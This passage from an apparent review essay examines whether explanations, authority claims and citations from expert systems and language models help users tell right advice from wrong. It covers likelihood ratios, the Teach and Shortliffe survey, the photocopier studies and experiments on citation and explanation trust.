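| With the authority claim | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| With a case-specific reason | 72 | 6 | 8% |

The authority claim increases acceptance by half and leaves the share of errors unchanged. A company that measured only acceptance would think the claim worked as well as the case-specific reason, or slightly better. Experiments, including some with citations and empty reasons, are needed to find out whether real users respond this strongly.

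The claim can't help users choose because it appears beside every recommendation, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds that a recommendation is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, both before and after a user reads it. The same is true of agreement from Goldman's colleague who goes along with the expert regardless: it leaves the odds unchanged. A convincing case-specific reason appears with probability 0.9 when the recommendation is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Its ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, the same as the 72 to 6 in the table.

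Mentioning the patient isn't enough to give a reason a ratio of 3. As the myxedema case showed, XPLAIN could have produced an equally fluent argument for a wrong rule. A user who found both arguments equally convincing would be no better at telling right advice from wrong than one who read about the cardiologists. Such a reason has an advantage only if wrong advice comes with visibly worse reasons and users know enough to notice.

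An appeal to authority can also vary from case to case. A program could report that two kidney specialists had reviewed the rule behind one dose, and that no specialist had reviewed the rule behind another. If unreviewed rules were wrong more often, this would help users decide which doses to check, even without a medical argument for either dose.

### When more acceptance is better

A defender of the blanket claim could reply that the users in the example were too suspicious, since the program was right 80% of the time and they rejected 32 good recommendations. Whether accepting more of the advice would help depends on what users do when they reject it.

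Suppose a physician who rejects a recommendation chooses the treatment unaided, and is right half the time, whether or not the program was right. Without the authority claim, the physician accepts 48 right recommendations and chooses correctly for 20 of the 40 patients whose recommendations were rejected, which makes 68 correct treatments. With the claim, the physician accepts 72 right recommendations and chooses correctly for 5 of the 10 patients whose recommendations were rejected, which makes 77. If the physician is right 90% of the time unaided, the claim reduces the number of correct treatments from 84 to 81, because the physician defers more often to a less accurate program. The claim makes no difference to the total when the physician is right 80% of the time, the same as the program.

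This supports Hardwig's advice to defer, but only for people who know less than the source. Many users of medical expert systems are physicians, who may do better than the program on some patients but not on others. Both physicians in the example do better with the case-specific reason, one choosing 83 correct treatments and the other about 92. These totals count all errors equally, although a single overdose of digitalis may do more harm than several cautious underdoses.

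The blanket claim that eminent physicians helped build a program may also help a hospital choose between programs, even though it can't help distinguish one dose from another. Suppose eminent physicians helped build 60% of reliable programs but only 20% of unreliable ones. A true claim then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the program's being reliable, so a buyer who had thought the chances even should now put them at 3 to 1. The claim loses this value if every seller makes it regardless of whether it's true.

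Knowing who advised a program's builders is a poor substitute for a published track record, since excellent physicians might contribute to a program that combines their rules badly. If users learn that a program has been right in 80 of its last 100 cases, and the next cases are similar, they have good reason to trust it more in general. Splitting the record by type of patient would also show them where to be careful.

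Di Nucci argues that if an AI system's advice is consistently reliable, we ought to trust it even if we don't understand it. But he sees a difficulty in fields such as policymaking, where opponents can easily contest advice if nobody knows the grounds for it. A physician faces the same problem when a colleague challenges a dose that a program recommended. The program's record is a reason to take the dose seriously, but it doesn't help them decide whether this patient is an exception.

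### Knowledge without understanding

If a reliable program recommends a lower dose and the physician has good reason to trust it, the physician may come to *know* that the dose should be lower. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) helps explain why such knowledge can fall short of understanding. Hills discusses whether people should accept moral judgments on someone else's word, and assumes that trusting others on non-moral matters is normally fine. Her worries about moral character therefore don't apply to doses of digitalis, but her account of understanding does.

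Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. For the digitalis rule, a physician who understands why high calcium calls for a lower dose can:

- follow someone else's explanation of it, and give one in their own words;
- infer from the effects of calcium and digitalis on the heart that the dose should be lower, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as low potassium;
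- supply the correct reason when told only that the dose should be lower, and do the same in a similar case.

Someone who hears only that the best cardiologists recommend a lower dose gains none of these abilities. Hearing the medical reason too helps, but a person can memorize that reason and still not know what to do about potassium. Hills compares understanding to practical skills such as swimming and riding a bicycle, which people learn through practice and rarely just by being told.

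Some philosophers reject this picture, and Hills acknowledges that many of them equate understanding why something is true with knowing why it is true. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony can provide moral understanding. If so, a program that lets users ask follow-up questions might convey more than Hills's account suggests. A fixed sentence about the builders would still not be enough, because it gives the user no medical reason to discuss.

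A user can understand the medicine without understanding the program. A cardiologist, for example, may know why calcium matters but not whether the program checks for it. An appeal to authority provides neither kind of understanding, so even a user who is right to accept it needs another way to learn where the program fails.

Hills retells an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that shows how deference can be reasonable and still leave this gap. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can recognize blatant cases, but he misses subtle ones and often can't see the reasons when women point them out. Jones thinks he should take the women's word that certain men are sexist. If they are right, Peter will reach the correct verdict about those men, but he will still need to ask about the next man.

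## What users say they want

In a mail survey in the summer of 1980, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians who had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing what a program would have to do before they accepted it as a consultant. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports that the physicians rated a program's ability to explain its decisions as most important, well ahead of never making a mistake.

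### The Stanford survey

The sample was 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for the tutorial. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who had not registered. Teach and Shortliffe contacted 149 such physicians, so the response rate in this group was 41%. Another 29 respondents were not physicians (this number is misprinted as 129 in one table).

Respondents marked how far they agreed with 15 statements about what a consultation program should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the physicians' average ratings for seven of the statements:

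| Rank | The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| 2 | be portable and flexible, for use at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 7 | simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 13 | never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
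| 15 | become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The survey didn't test whether physicians preferred explanation to accuracy, because none of them had to choose between an accurate program that couldn't explain itself and a less accurate one that could. A physician could think it unrealistic to demand that a program never make mistakes and still care a great deal whether it was right 95% of the time or 80%. The physicians also disagreed much more about infallibility than about explanation (standard deviations of about 1.3 and 0.8), so a good number of them probably did want a program that never made mistakes.

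Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was impressively accurate. They recommended that a system "justify its advice in terms that are understandable and persuasive". But the statement the physicians rated used the word "explain". Someone who strongly agreed with it might have wanted medical reasons, a list of the rules the program used, or both.

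About half of those who attended the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating of the 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while the order of the demands stayed the same. Learning more about these programs seems to have made physicians ask more of them, although the teachers were researchers who built such systems and may have passed on their own priorities.

The paper is inconsistent about how far its results apply. It cautions in a footnote against generalizing with certainty to physicians nationally, because almost everyone in the sample had academic ties, but its recommendations say there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. Later accounts left out such details. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey list the six most important demands under the heading "What Physicians Want", without the ratings or the number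 of physicians surveyed.

### Questions people ask during use

In Swartout's informal trials of 1979, medical students and fellows asked about the Digitalis Advisor's methods, its reasons, and the meaning of the questions it asked. XPLAIN could later describe its methods and give its reasons, but it could not clear up a misunderstanding about a word such as "stable".

These questions are better evidence of what people need than ratings on a form, because they came up during a task. But Swartout doesn't report how many people took part, and asking took almost no effort because he was there to answer aloud.

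Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed studies of mostly knowledge-based systems and concluded that users won't open explanations that take "too much" effort to reach. Users want explanations when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they need a particular fact to continue. Swartout's user who thought the digitalis target looked low is an example of the first. Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically if this doesn't get in the user's way, or putting them behind a link.

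Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday software that adapts to its users. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think that looking at an explanation would not be worth the effort. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. Bunt and colleagues chose what they call "low-cost" systems, so the 7% figure may not apply to a program that sets drug doses.

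A low rate of opening explanations also doesn't prove that they are useless. If a program is wrong 5% of the time and its users open the explanation in exactly those cases, a rate of 5% is ideal. If they open it in a random 5% of cases, they will miss nearly all the errors. To tell these two patterns apart, researchers would have to record whether the program was right each time someone opened an explanation.

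### What clinicians want from AI systems

Much of the recent evidence about clinicians comes from interviews. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff who had used or tried AI systems with explanations. Most of the systems predicted a risk, such as infection, and showed which facts about the patient contributed most to the prediction.

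In nine of the studies, staff wanted explanations so that they could check the output. For example, dietitians looked at the factors behind a malnutrition score when they doubted it. In two studies, participants were interested in the reasons for the output but not in the model itself. One physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works", and wanted to know which factors and values to look at. In two other studies, some participants wanted to understand the model as a whole. A 2023 survey, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found that more than 87% of respondents thought it important to know how much each factor contributed. They considered the mathematics behind the model significantly less important.

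Clinicians often check an output by comparing it with what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular specialists looked at charts made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Many liked the charts because what they showed matched their clinical experience. One was pleased to see that the blood test they would have guessed was at the top, while another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted AI to confirm their actions rather than offer new ideas when guidelines already determined what to do.

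This kind of check can reveal that a program relies on something absurd, but it often misses mistakes that the program and the clinician share. A physician who wrongly believed that myxedema made the heart more sensitive to digitalis would have found how the old Digitalis Advisor handled the condition reassuring.

Many clinicians also want explanations to help them decide what to do next. Participants in eight of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed wanted information they could act on, such as which risk factors they could change. Most of the systems were not designed to provide it. For example, a program might rate patients as high-risk partly because their doctors had ordered a certain test, but canceling the test would not lower their risk.

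In another of the reviewed studies, a program scored the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and displayed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results nearby. Physicians wanted this information, but seeing it led them to assume wrongly that the program had used it to calculate the score.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) tested how much a wrong or conflicting explanation would bother clinicians. They showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses a prototype that warned of deteriorating patients. Each correct warning came with two explanations from different methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second method left that sign out.

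The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, provided the warning was accurate. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then examine the patient. This makes sense if an alert is only a prompt to check the patient. It would make less sense for a dosing program, whose user may have no quick way to check the answer. The exercise also included only correct warnings, while clinicians on the ward have to decide how to respond before they know whether a warning is right.

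In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software for reading electrocardiograms. Most had no particular preference for knowing how an algorithm reached its decision if high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency physician wanted "to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things".

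This result is compatible with the Stanford one, although the two seem opposed. The Stanford physicians were willing to accept a program that made mistakes, and an explanation might help them notice those mistakes. A guarantee of accuracy removes much of the need for explanations. The British clinicians had no such guarantee in practice, and one called the electrocardiogram software already in use "wildly inaccurate".

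Some users ask for evidence of authority. Van Dort and colleagues describe doctors and nurses at two American hospitals who wanted to know that clinicians had helped develop a system or could give feedback on it. One senior doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted experts in treating deteriorating patients to endorse the algorithm. Mueller and colleagues warned that a similar claim, about "the best physicians in the country", might not be genuine. Clinicians in the first two studies also asked for evidence that the system worked, which an endorsement alone doesn't provide.

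### How often people open the sources

Chatbots and search engines now link to sources for many of their answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to results pages that had a summary.

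They also clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without one. The summaries may not account for all of this difference, because they appeared more often for long searches and questions. The 1% figure for clicks on the summaries' sources may also be slightly too low, since Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and reran the searches in April to find out what people had probably seen.

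In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but didn't mention the references. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, students hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with less accurate references.

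Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students judged answers by whether they sounded plausible. Some may have already known the answers, since one question was why leaves change color in the fall. The study was small, tested chatbots from mid-2025, and could not detect students who read a reference's title without moving the mouse. Still, it suggests that asking people to check an answer doesn't make them open its sources.

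Physicians may be no better at noticing weak citations. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed language models' answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the quality of the citations. A link that nobody opens works much like a credential, because readers can take it as a sign of support whether the source is good or bad.

A language model can also write out its reasoning at length, but reading it takes even more effort than opening a link. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tried to find errors in such reasoning and complained that it was too long, repetitive and hard to follow. Some checked the steps by searching the web or using their own knowledge, and one wanted a tool to review each step automatically.

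### Different reasons for wanting an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to understand the system, feel comfortable following its advice, or have something to tell another person. Surveys rarely separate these motives. A survey could do so by showing physicians a program's estimate of a patient's risk, with and without an explanation, and asking them to rate how well they understood the estimate, how well they could explain it to the patient, and how much they trusted it.

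Even if all three ratings were higher with the explanation, the reason would be unclear. Understanding might have led to trust, or physicians who liked the program might have given it high marks for everything. The ratings would also measure only how well physicians thought they understood the estimate. To test whether they did understand it, the researchers would have to ask them to predict the program's estimate for a new patient.

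Studies of clinicians give some evidence of each motive. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, a specialist who runs heart-lung machines during surgery hoped that explanations would reveal "the AI's mental model", both during an operation and in the review afterwards. This specialist apparently wanted to understand the system. The clinicians who wanted AI to confirm what they were already doing seem to have been looking more for reassurance.

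Some clinicians also want explanations for their patients' sake. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of the 20 clinicians interviewed would have more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one, if they knew the rationale. They thought the rationale could also help them discuss the decision with the patient. In Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues' study, one clinician wanted to give patients "some comfort to know that we understand the machines", but another found that explanations usually made patients more anxious.

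Explanations can also help in arguments with colleagues. A junior doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study expected AI tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A doctor who wants an explanation to use in an argument may prefer the most persuasive one to the most accurate.

Even when users say they don't understand a system, it can be unclear what they want. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 144 had decided against adopting AI. Of these, 58% said they didn't understand it well enough and 56% distrusted its accuracy. The physicians who cited poor understanding might want a reason with each recommendation or a general course on how AI works.

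*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, cites two studies in which explanations became more important when an AI system's answer differed from the clinician's view. The clinician's motive is unclear here too, since they might want to find the program's mistake or a good enough reason to accept its answer.

Physicians who strongly agree, in a survey like Teach and Shortliffe's, that a dosing program should explain its decisions may want explanations for different reasons. One may want to know which patients the program handles badly. Another may intend to follow the program anyway and want to feel less nervous about doing so. A third may need a sentence for the patient's chart in case the head of the department asks.

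If the program displayed only "Built with the country's best cardiologists", Gupta might relax and Hale would have something to write down, but Flores would be no better off. A researcher could begin to tell the three apart by recording when they opened the explanations and what they did next. Flores would open them before deciding and change the patient's details to see how the dose changed. Gupta would stop reading at the first reassuring line, and Hale would open the explanation after prescribing the drug and copy it into the chart.

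## Experiments on whether justifications win acceptance

Physicians say in surveys that they strongly want explanations, but surveys can't show whether an explanation changes anyone's mind about advice. Ye and Johnson tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995) by having twenty practicing auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes toward the system more than the other kinds of explanation did.

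### The parts of an argument

Ye and Johnson compared traces, justifications and explanations of strategy, meaning the system's overall approach to the problem. Clancey had distinguished support from strategy in much the same way when he examined MYCIN's rules.

The design drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument. Toulmin thought that arguments in every field share the same six parts, although what counts as good support differs between fields such as law and science. Yetim's *A Framework for Organizing Justifications for Strategic Use in Adaptive Interaction Contexts* (2008) reproduces Ye and Johnson's example of a company with an overdrawn bank account. The digitalis rule also fits Toulmin's model.

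| Part | Role | Auditing example | Digitalis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The firm is short of ready money | This patient needs a lower dose |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | Its accounts show a cash overdraft | The patient's calcium is 13 |
| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | It has no cash to repay debts as they come due | High calcium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm |
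| Backing | Why anyone should trust the warrant | Accounting principles treat its other assets as harder to spend than cash | Research on the heart |
| Qualifier | How certain the claim is | "It is likely" | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions that would defeat the claim | There are current reasons for the overdraft | The laboratory mixed up two blood samples |

A typical rule in an expert system contains only data, a qualifier and a claim. In MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides*, the data were three facts about the organism, the qualifier was 0.6, and the claim was the organism's name. A trace is a chain of such rules. Yetim explains that a system's builders can make it produce justifications as well by adding a warrant to each rule, and backing in case someone challenges the warrant. They might also attach a textbook reference to show which authority the knowledge came from.

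This recipe omits the rebuttal, the part a user most needs when deciding whether to reject the advice. Suppose a toy manufacturer overdraws its account every November to build up stock, and repays the bank in January when the shops pay their bills. The warrant and backing in the table still sound convincing, so an auditor who reads only those might report a problem that doesn't exist. If the auditor also read about the exception, they would know to ask why the account was overdrawn.

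### What the auditors' change of mind shows

Ye and Johnson measured changes in the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. They found that explanations can make advice more acceptable, and that justification is the most effective type. This supports part of what Mueller and colleagues later suspected, that a justification may help get a system adopted. However, twenty people is a small sample for comparing three kinds of explanation, and the result doesn't show whether the auditors knew how the system worked or where it would fail.

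It also doesn't show that the auditors were gullible. Auditors can check a warrant against what they know about accounting, and if it holds up, they have good grounds for more confidence. But suppose a justification raises an auditor's confidence in a conclusion from 60% to 80%. This is an improvement if such conclusions are right 80% of the time, but a mistake if they are right 60% of the time. Experiments that measure only acceptance can't show whether a change in belief was good, because that depends on whether the advice was right.

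These experiments also can't show whether an explanation is faithful. The auditors judged text from a simulated system, and they would have had the same reasons to be convinced by a real system that printed the same sentences but reached its conclusions some other way.

Mueller and colleagues describe another auditing experiment with similar limits, conducted by Swinney in 1995. Swinney gave 41 professional auditors printouts of an expert system's conclusions and explanations for a hypothetical audit. He recorded whether the auditors agreed with the system, but did not evaluate how good the explanations were.

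### Fields where nobody can check the answer

Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. They didn't test this by comparing auditors with people in a field where decisions are easy to check. If they are right, justifications are persuasive in the fields where a bad one can go undetected the longest.

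A driver who believes a mechanic's mistaken theory about the engine finds out when the car won't start, but an auditor who wrongly concludes that a firm is healthy may not find out for years, if ever. Even if the firm collapses, a recession or a dishonest manager might be to blame. Mistakes in dosing digitalis fall somewhere in between, because an overdose can disturb the heart's rhythm within days, but so can the heart disease the drug was meant to treat.

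Goldman considered an expert's past success perhaps the best evidence available to a layperson, but in such fields this evidence is scarce. Users therefore have to rely more on the reasons given, and have fewer chances to discover that a convincing reason came with bad advice. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) warns that explanations of a system's incorrect behavior may mislead users, particularly those who can't easily judge whether the system is correct.

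### Effects on other ratings

A year before the auditing study, Everett (1994) ran a larger experiment for a doctoral dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*. In the experiment, 260 students used a simulated expert system that matched products with manufacturing methods. Everett varied what the explanations contained, how the system presented them, and whether they appeared automatically or only when the student pressed a key.

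Facts helped the students clarify the advice, traces helped them arrive at the system's answer themselves ("duplication"), and justifications made them more inclined to approve the advice ("ratification"). This fits rather well with the worry that justifications can win acceptance without understanding.

Justifications also improved nearly every rating the students gave, even for qualities that justifications should not affect, such as ease of use. Students who liked the justifications may have rated the whole system higher, which seems more likely than that the task felt easier once the advice made sense. If they did, users' ratings of their own understanding may be just as unreliable.

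Everett also found that having to press even one key might discourage users from viewing an explanation, and so lower their opinion of the system.

Gregor and Benbasat concluded from their 1999 review that explanations following Toulmin's model "should be more persuasive" and lead to greater trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. According to Yetim, they expected this because such explanations contain the same elements as the arguments people find convincing in conversation. They thought the effect might extend from the explanation to the whole system. That would have a drawback, since a good argument for one piece of advice would also make users more willing to accept unrelated advice.

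Citing Ye and Johnson's results, Yetim designed a way for a recommender system to store several justifications for the same product and choose the one most effective at persuading a customer to buy it. For instance, it could justify recommending hypertext software for editing a book by saying that the software met accessibility standards or that experiments had found this kind of reading efficient. Both reasons might be true, but the system decides what to recommend before it decides which reason to display. The customer therefore sees the argument expected to persuade them and does not learn which consideration mattered most.

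### Empty reasons at a photocopier

If people accept advice more readily when it comes with a good reason, they may be responding to the content of the reason or just to being given one. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tried to separate these two effects by giving some people a reason that contained no information.

An experimenter at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which added no information because that is what a photocopier is for. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information, after the placebo.

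The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favor counted as small if the other person had more pages than that, and large if they had fewer. These are the shares of people who agreed:

| Reason given | Small favor | Large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favor was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favor was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favor when given any reason, and start paying attention to the reason's content when agreeing would take some effort.

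The samples are too small to support much confidence in this. The famous result for small favors depends on 14 of 15 people agreeing rather than 9 of 15. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so it is just over two standard errors from zero. The claim that an empty reason helps more with small favors than with large ones is even less certain, because that comparison has a standard error of 19 points. The man who ran half of the sessions also knew the hypothesis.

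Popular accounts often leave out the large favors. Gelman quotes a business book and a news story that present the word "because" as almost magical. When he combines small and large favors, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The empty reason's 12.5-point advantage over no reason has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance.

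Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran new photocopier studies and did not reproduce the original result. In the first of four studies, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so people were evidently paying attention to the content of the reason. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to replicate the result. Folkes used different wording and conditions, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that nothing in the paper changed their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That position is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that any reason will do.

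The 1978 paper also includes an experiment on written requests. Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless five-question survey to people from the Manhattan telephone directory and to physicians from its Yellow Pages. The cover letter had no letterhead or other sign of authority. Physicians returned the survey more often when the letter took a familiar form, either a signed request or an unsigned demand, than when it took an unfamiliar one (55% of 20 versus 32% of 19). Other people showed no such preference. Langer and colleagues suggested that physicians had learned to respond to the usual form of a letter through long experience of correspondence. The groups were small, so the result is only a hint that education may not protect readers from responding to form.

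It is hard to say which of the photocopier results should apply to an expert system. A dose of digitalis matters far more than a place in a queue, so physicians might be expected to think about the reason, as people did when the favor was large. But agreeing to the large favor meant waiting while someone copied 20 pages, whereas accepting a dosing program's advice is usually easier than refusing it, since a physician who refuses has to work out another dose. If effort is what makes people pay attention, accepting the advice may not require enough of it. People at the photocopier also didn't have to believe anything in order to agree. They only had to decide whether to let a stranger go first, and someone might do that out of politeness while noticing that the reason was silly.

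### Empty reasons from a program

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. In a laboratory, 30 people used a prototype of a program that recommends food. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received placebic ones. The results indicated that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones.

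This would be worrying if it held up, because a company could then win trust without giving any information. But the study had 30 people in three groups, or about ten per group, so a difference between real and empty explanations would have to approach a full standard deviation before a typical statistical test detected it. The study shows that empty explanations deserve more research, but it can't show that they work as well as real ones. Eiband and colleagues are suitably cautious and say only that placebic explanations "may" have this effect.

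Other experiments found that bad explanations can lower people's opinion of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people a program that classified images and explained each decision. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the program's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Papenmeier also found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust.

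These findings are only partly reassuring. They suggest that users don't accept every explanation, but the participants in Nourani and colleagues' experiment trusted the program too little because the way it worked made no sense to them. A program that used a strange but reliable method would do badly in the same test, which would give its developers a reason to replace its accurate explanations with more familiar ones.

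A plausible but unfaithful explanation should be harder to resist than an obviously senseless one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call such explanations "bogus" in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers, with help from an AI system. People tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. However, almost everyone has opinions about pop songs, while a patient reading about automaticity and ventricular fibrillation has no such intuition to rely on.

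Papenmeier found that a program's accuracy mattered more for trust than whether it explained itself, and that meaningful explanations could not trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This suggests that users who can see a program's mistakes will act on them. It is weaker evidence about auditing, where mistakes are hard to see. Papenmeier also noticed that the trust people reported did not match the trust they showed in their behavior, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on self-reports, such as Eiband and colleagues'.

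### Citations as a reason to believe

None of these experiments showed users a sentence like "Built with the country's best cardiologists". The nearest equivalent is a citation, which most readers never open. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how much users trust answers with irrelevant citations.

In one experiment, 303 people recruited online in March 2024 were each invited to ask a chatbot ten questions on any topic. GPT-4 generated the answers, which were cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. Others got random links from searches for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages. Each person rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10.

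Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations added 0.39 points to an answer's rating. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones.

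The paper's summary states that the increase in trust held "even when the citations were random". The figures only weakly support this. Subtracting 0.27 from 0.39 leaves random citations 0.12 points ahead of no citations. Given the spread of the ratings and the size of the groups, that difference has a standard error of roughly 0.11, so it could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is greater, because the analysis treated the 3,040 ratings as independent when they came from only about 300 people, and someone who gives one answer a 9 will probably give the next one a high score too. The evidence that relevant citations increase trust is considerably better, though the same problem makes it less certain than it looks.

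Even the relevant citations were justifications after the fact. GPT-4 had already written its answer when the search engine searched for pages to go with it, much as RIETO searched for textbook support for a finished production plan. The links therefore could not have made the answers more accurate, but people still trusted answers more when they included links.

Checking the links might have justified participants' trust, but they rarely did so. Holding the mouse over a citation displayed its web address, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. More than half never did it. Those given five links were more likely to look at one than those given a single link (58% against 25%), so extra citations may encourage a little checking even if they don't increase trust.

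People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people check when they are already suspicious, which fits the view that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the experiment can't rule out that a disappointing link lowered the rating. People who discovered that a link was irrelevant did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less. This is puzzling, because an irrelevant link is a good reason to doubt the system that supplied it. They may have blamed a glitch, or the address alone may not have made the problem obvious.

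### Length and confidence

Lacave and Díez write that without explanations, users would be unable to reject a system's wrong advice and reluctant to accept its correct advice. Ding and colleagues could address only the second problem, because their participants asked whatever they liked and nobody scored the answers as right or wrong. There is therefore no way to tell whether a rating of 8 was too high.

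In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used questions with known answers, which let them check whether added confidence was deserved. The 301 participants read a language model's answer and explanation for a multiple-choice or trivia question, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now well out of date. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so between 50% and 63% of the answers were right.

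In one experiment, 179 people saw models' answers with a long explanation, a short one, or none. Long explanations were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The version with no explanation gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one.

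The longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by calculating how often a person would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the long explanations scored 54%, and those who read the nine-word version, with a tenth of the text, scored 57%, a difference small enough to be chance.

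An explanation of a hundred words contains far more than "because I have to make copies", so these weren't empty reasons in Langer's sense. But a long paragraph about colliding carts may have the same effect on a reader who knows too little physics to find its flaw. Steyvers and colleagues think people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. They also suggest that language models may have learned to write long explanations because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

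Newer models make fewer mistakes, so trusting a long explanation too much does less harm. But readers still respond to long explanations the same way, and the remaining mistakes may come with explanations that are just as long.

Short statements of uncertainty helped people judge models' answers more than long explanations did. The probability that a model assigned internally to its answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, while people reading the models' usual explanations managed about 60%. The explanations left out information about reliability that the internal probabilities contained. People responded strongly to phrases such as "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers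 from wrong ones.

"I am not sure that the answer is A" helps because, unlike the sentence about the cardiologists, it varies with the quality of the answer. It helps even though it doesn't justify anything or explain how the model chose A.

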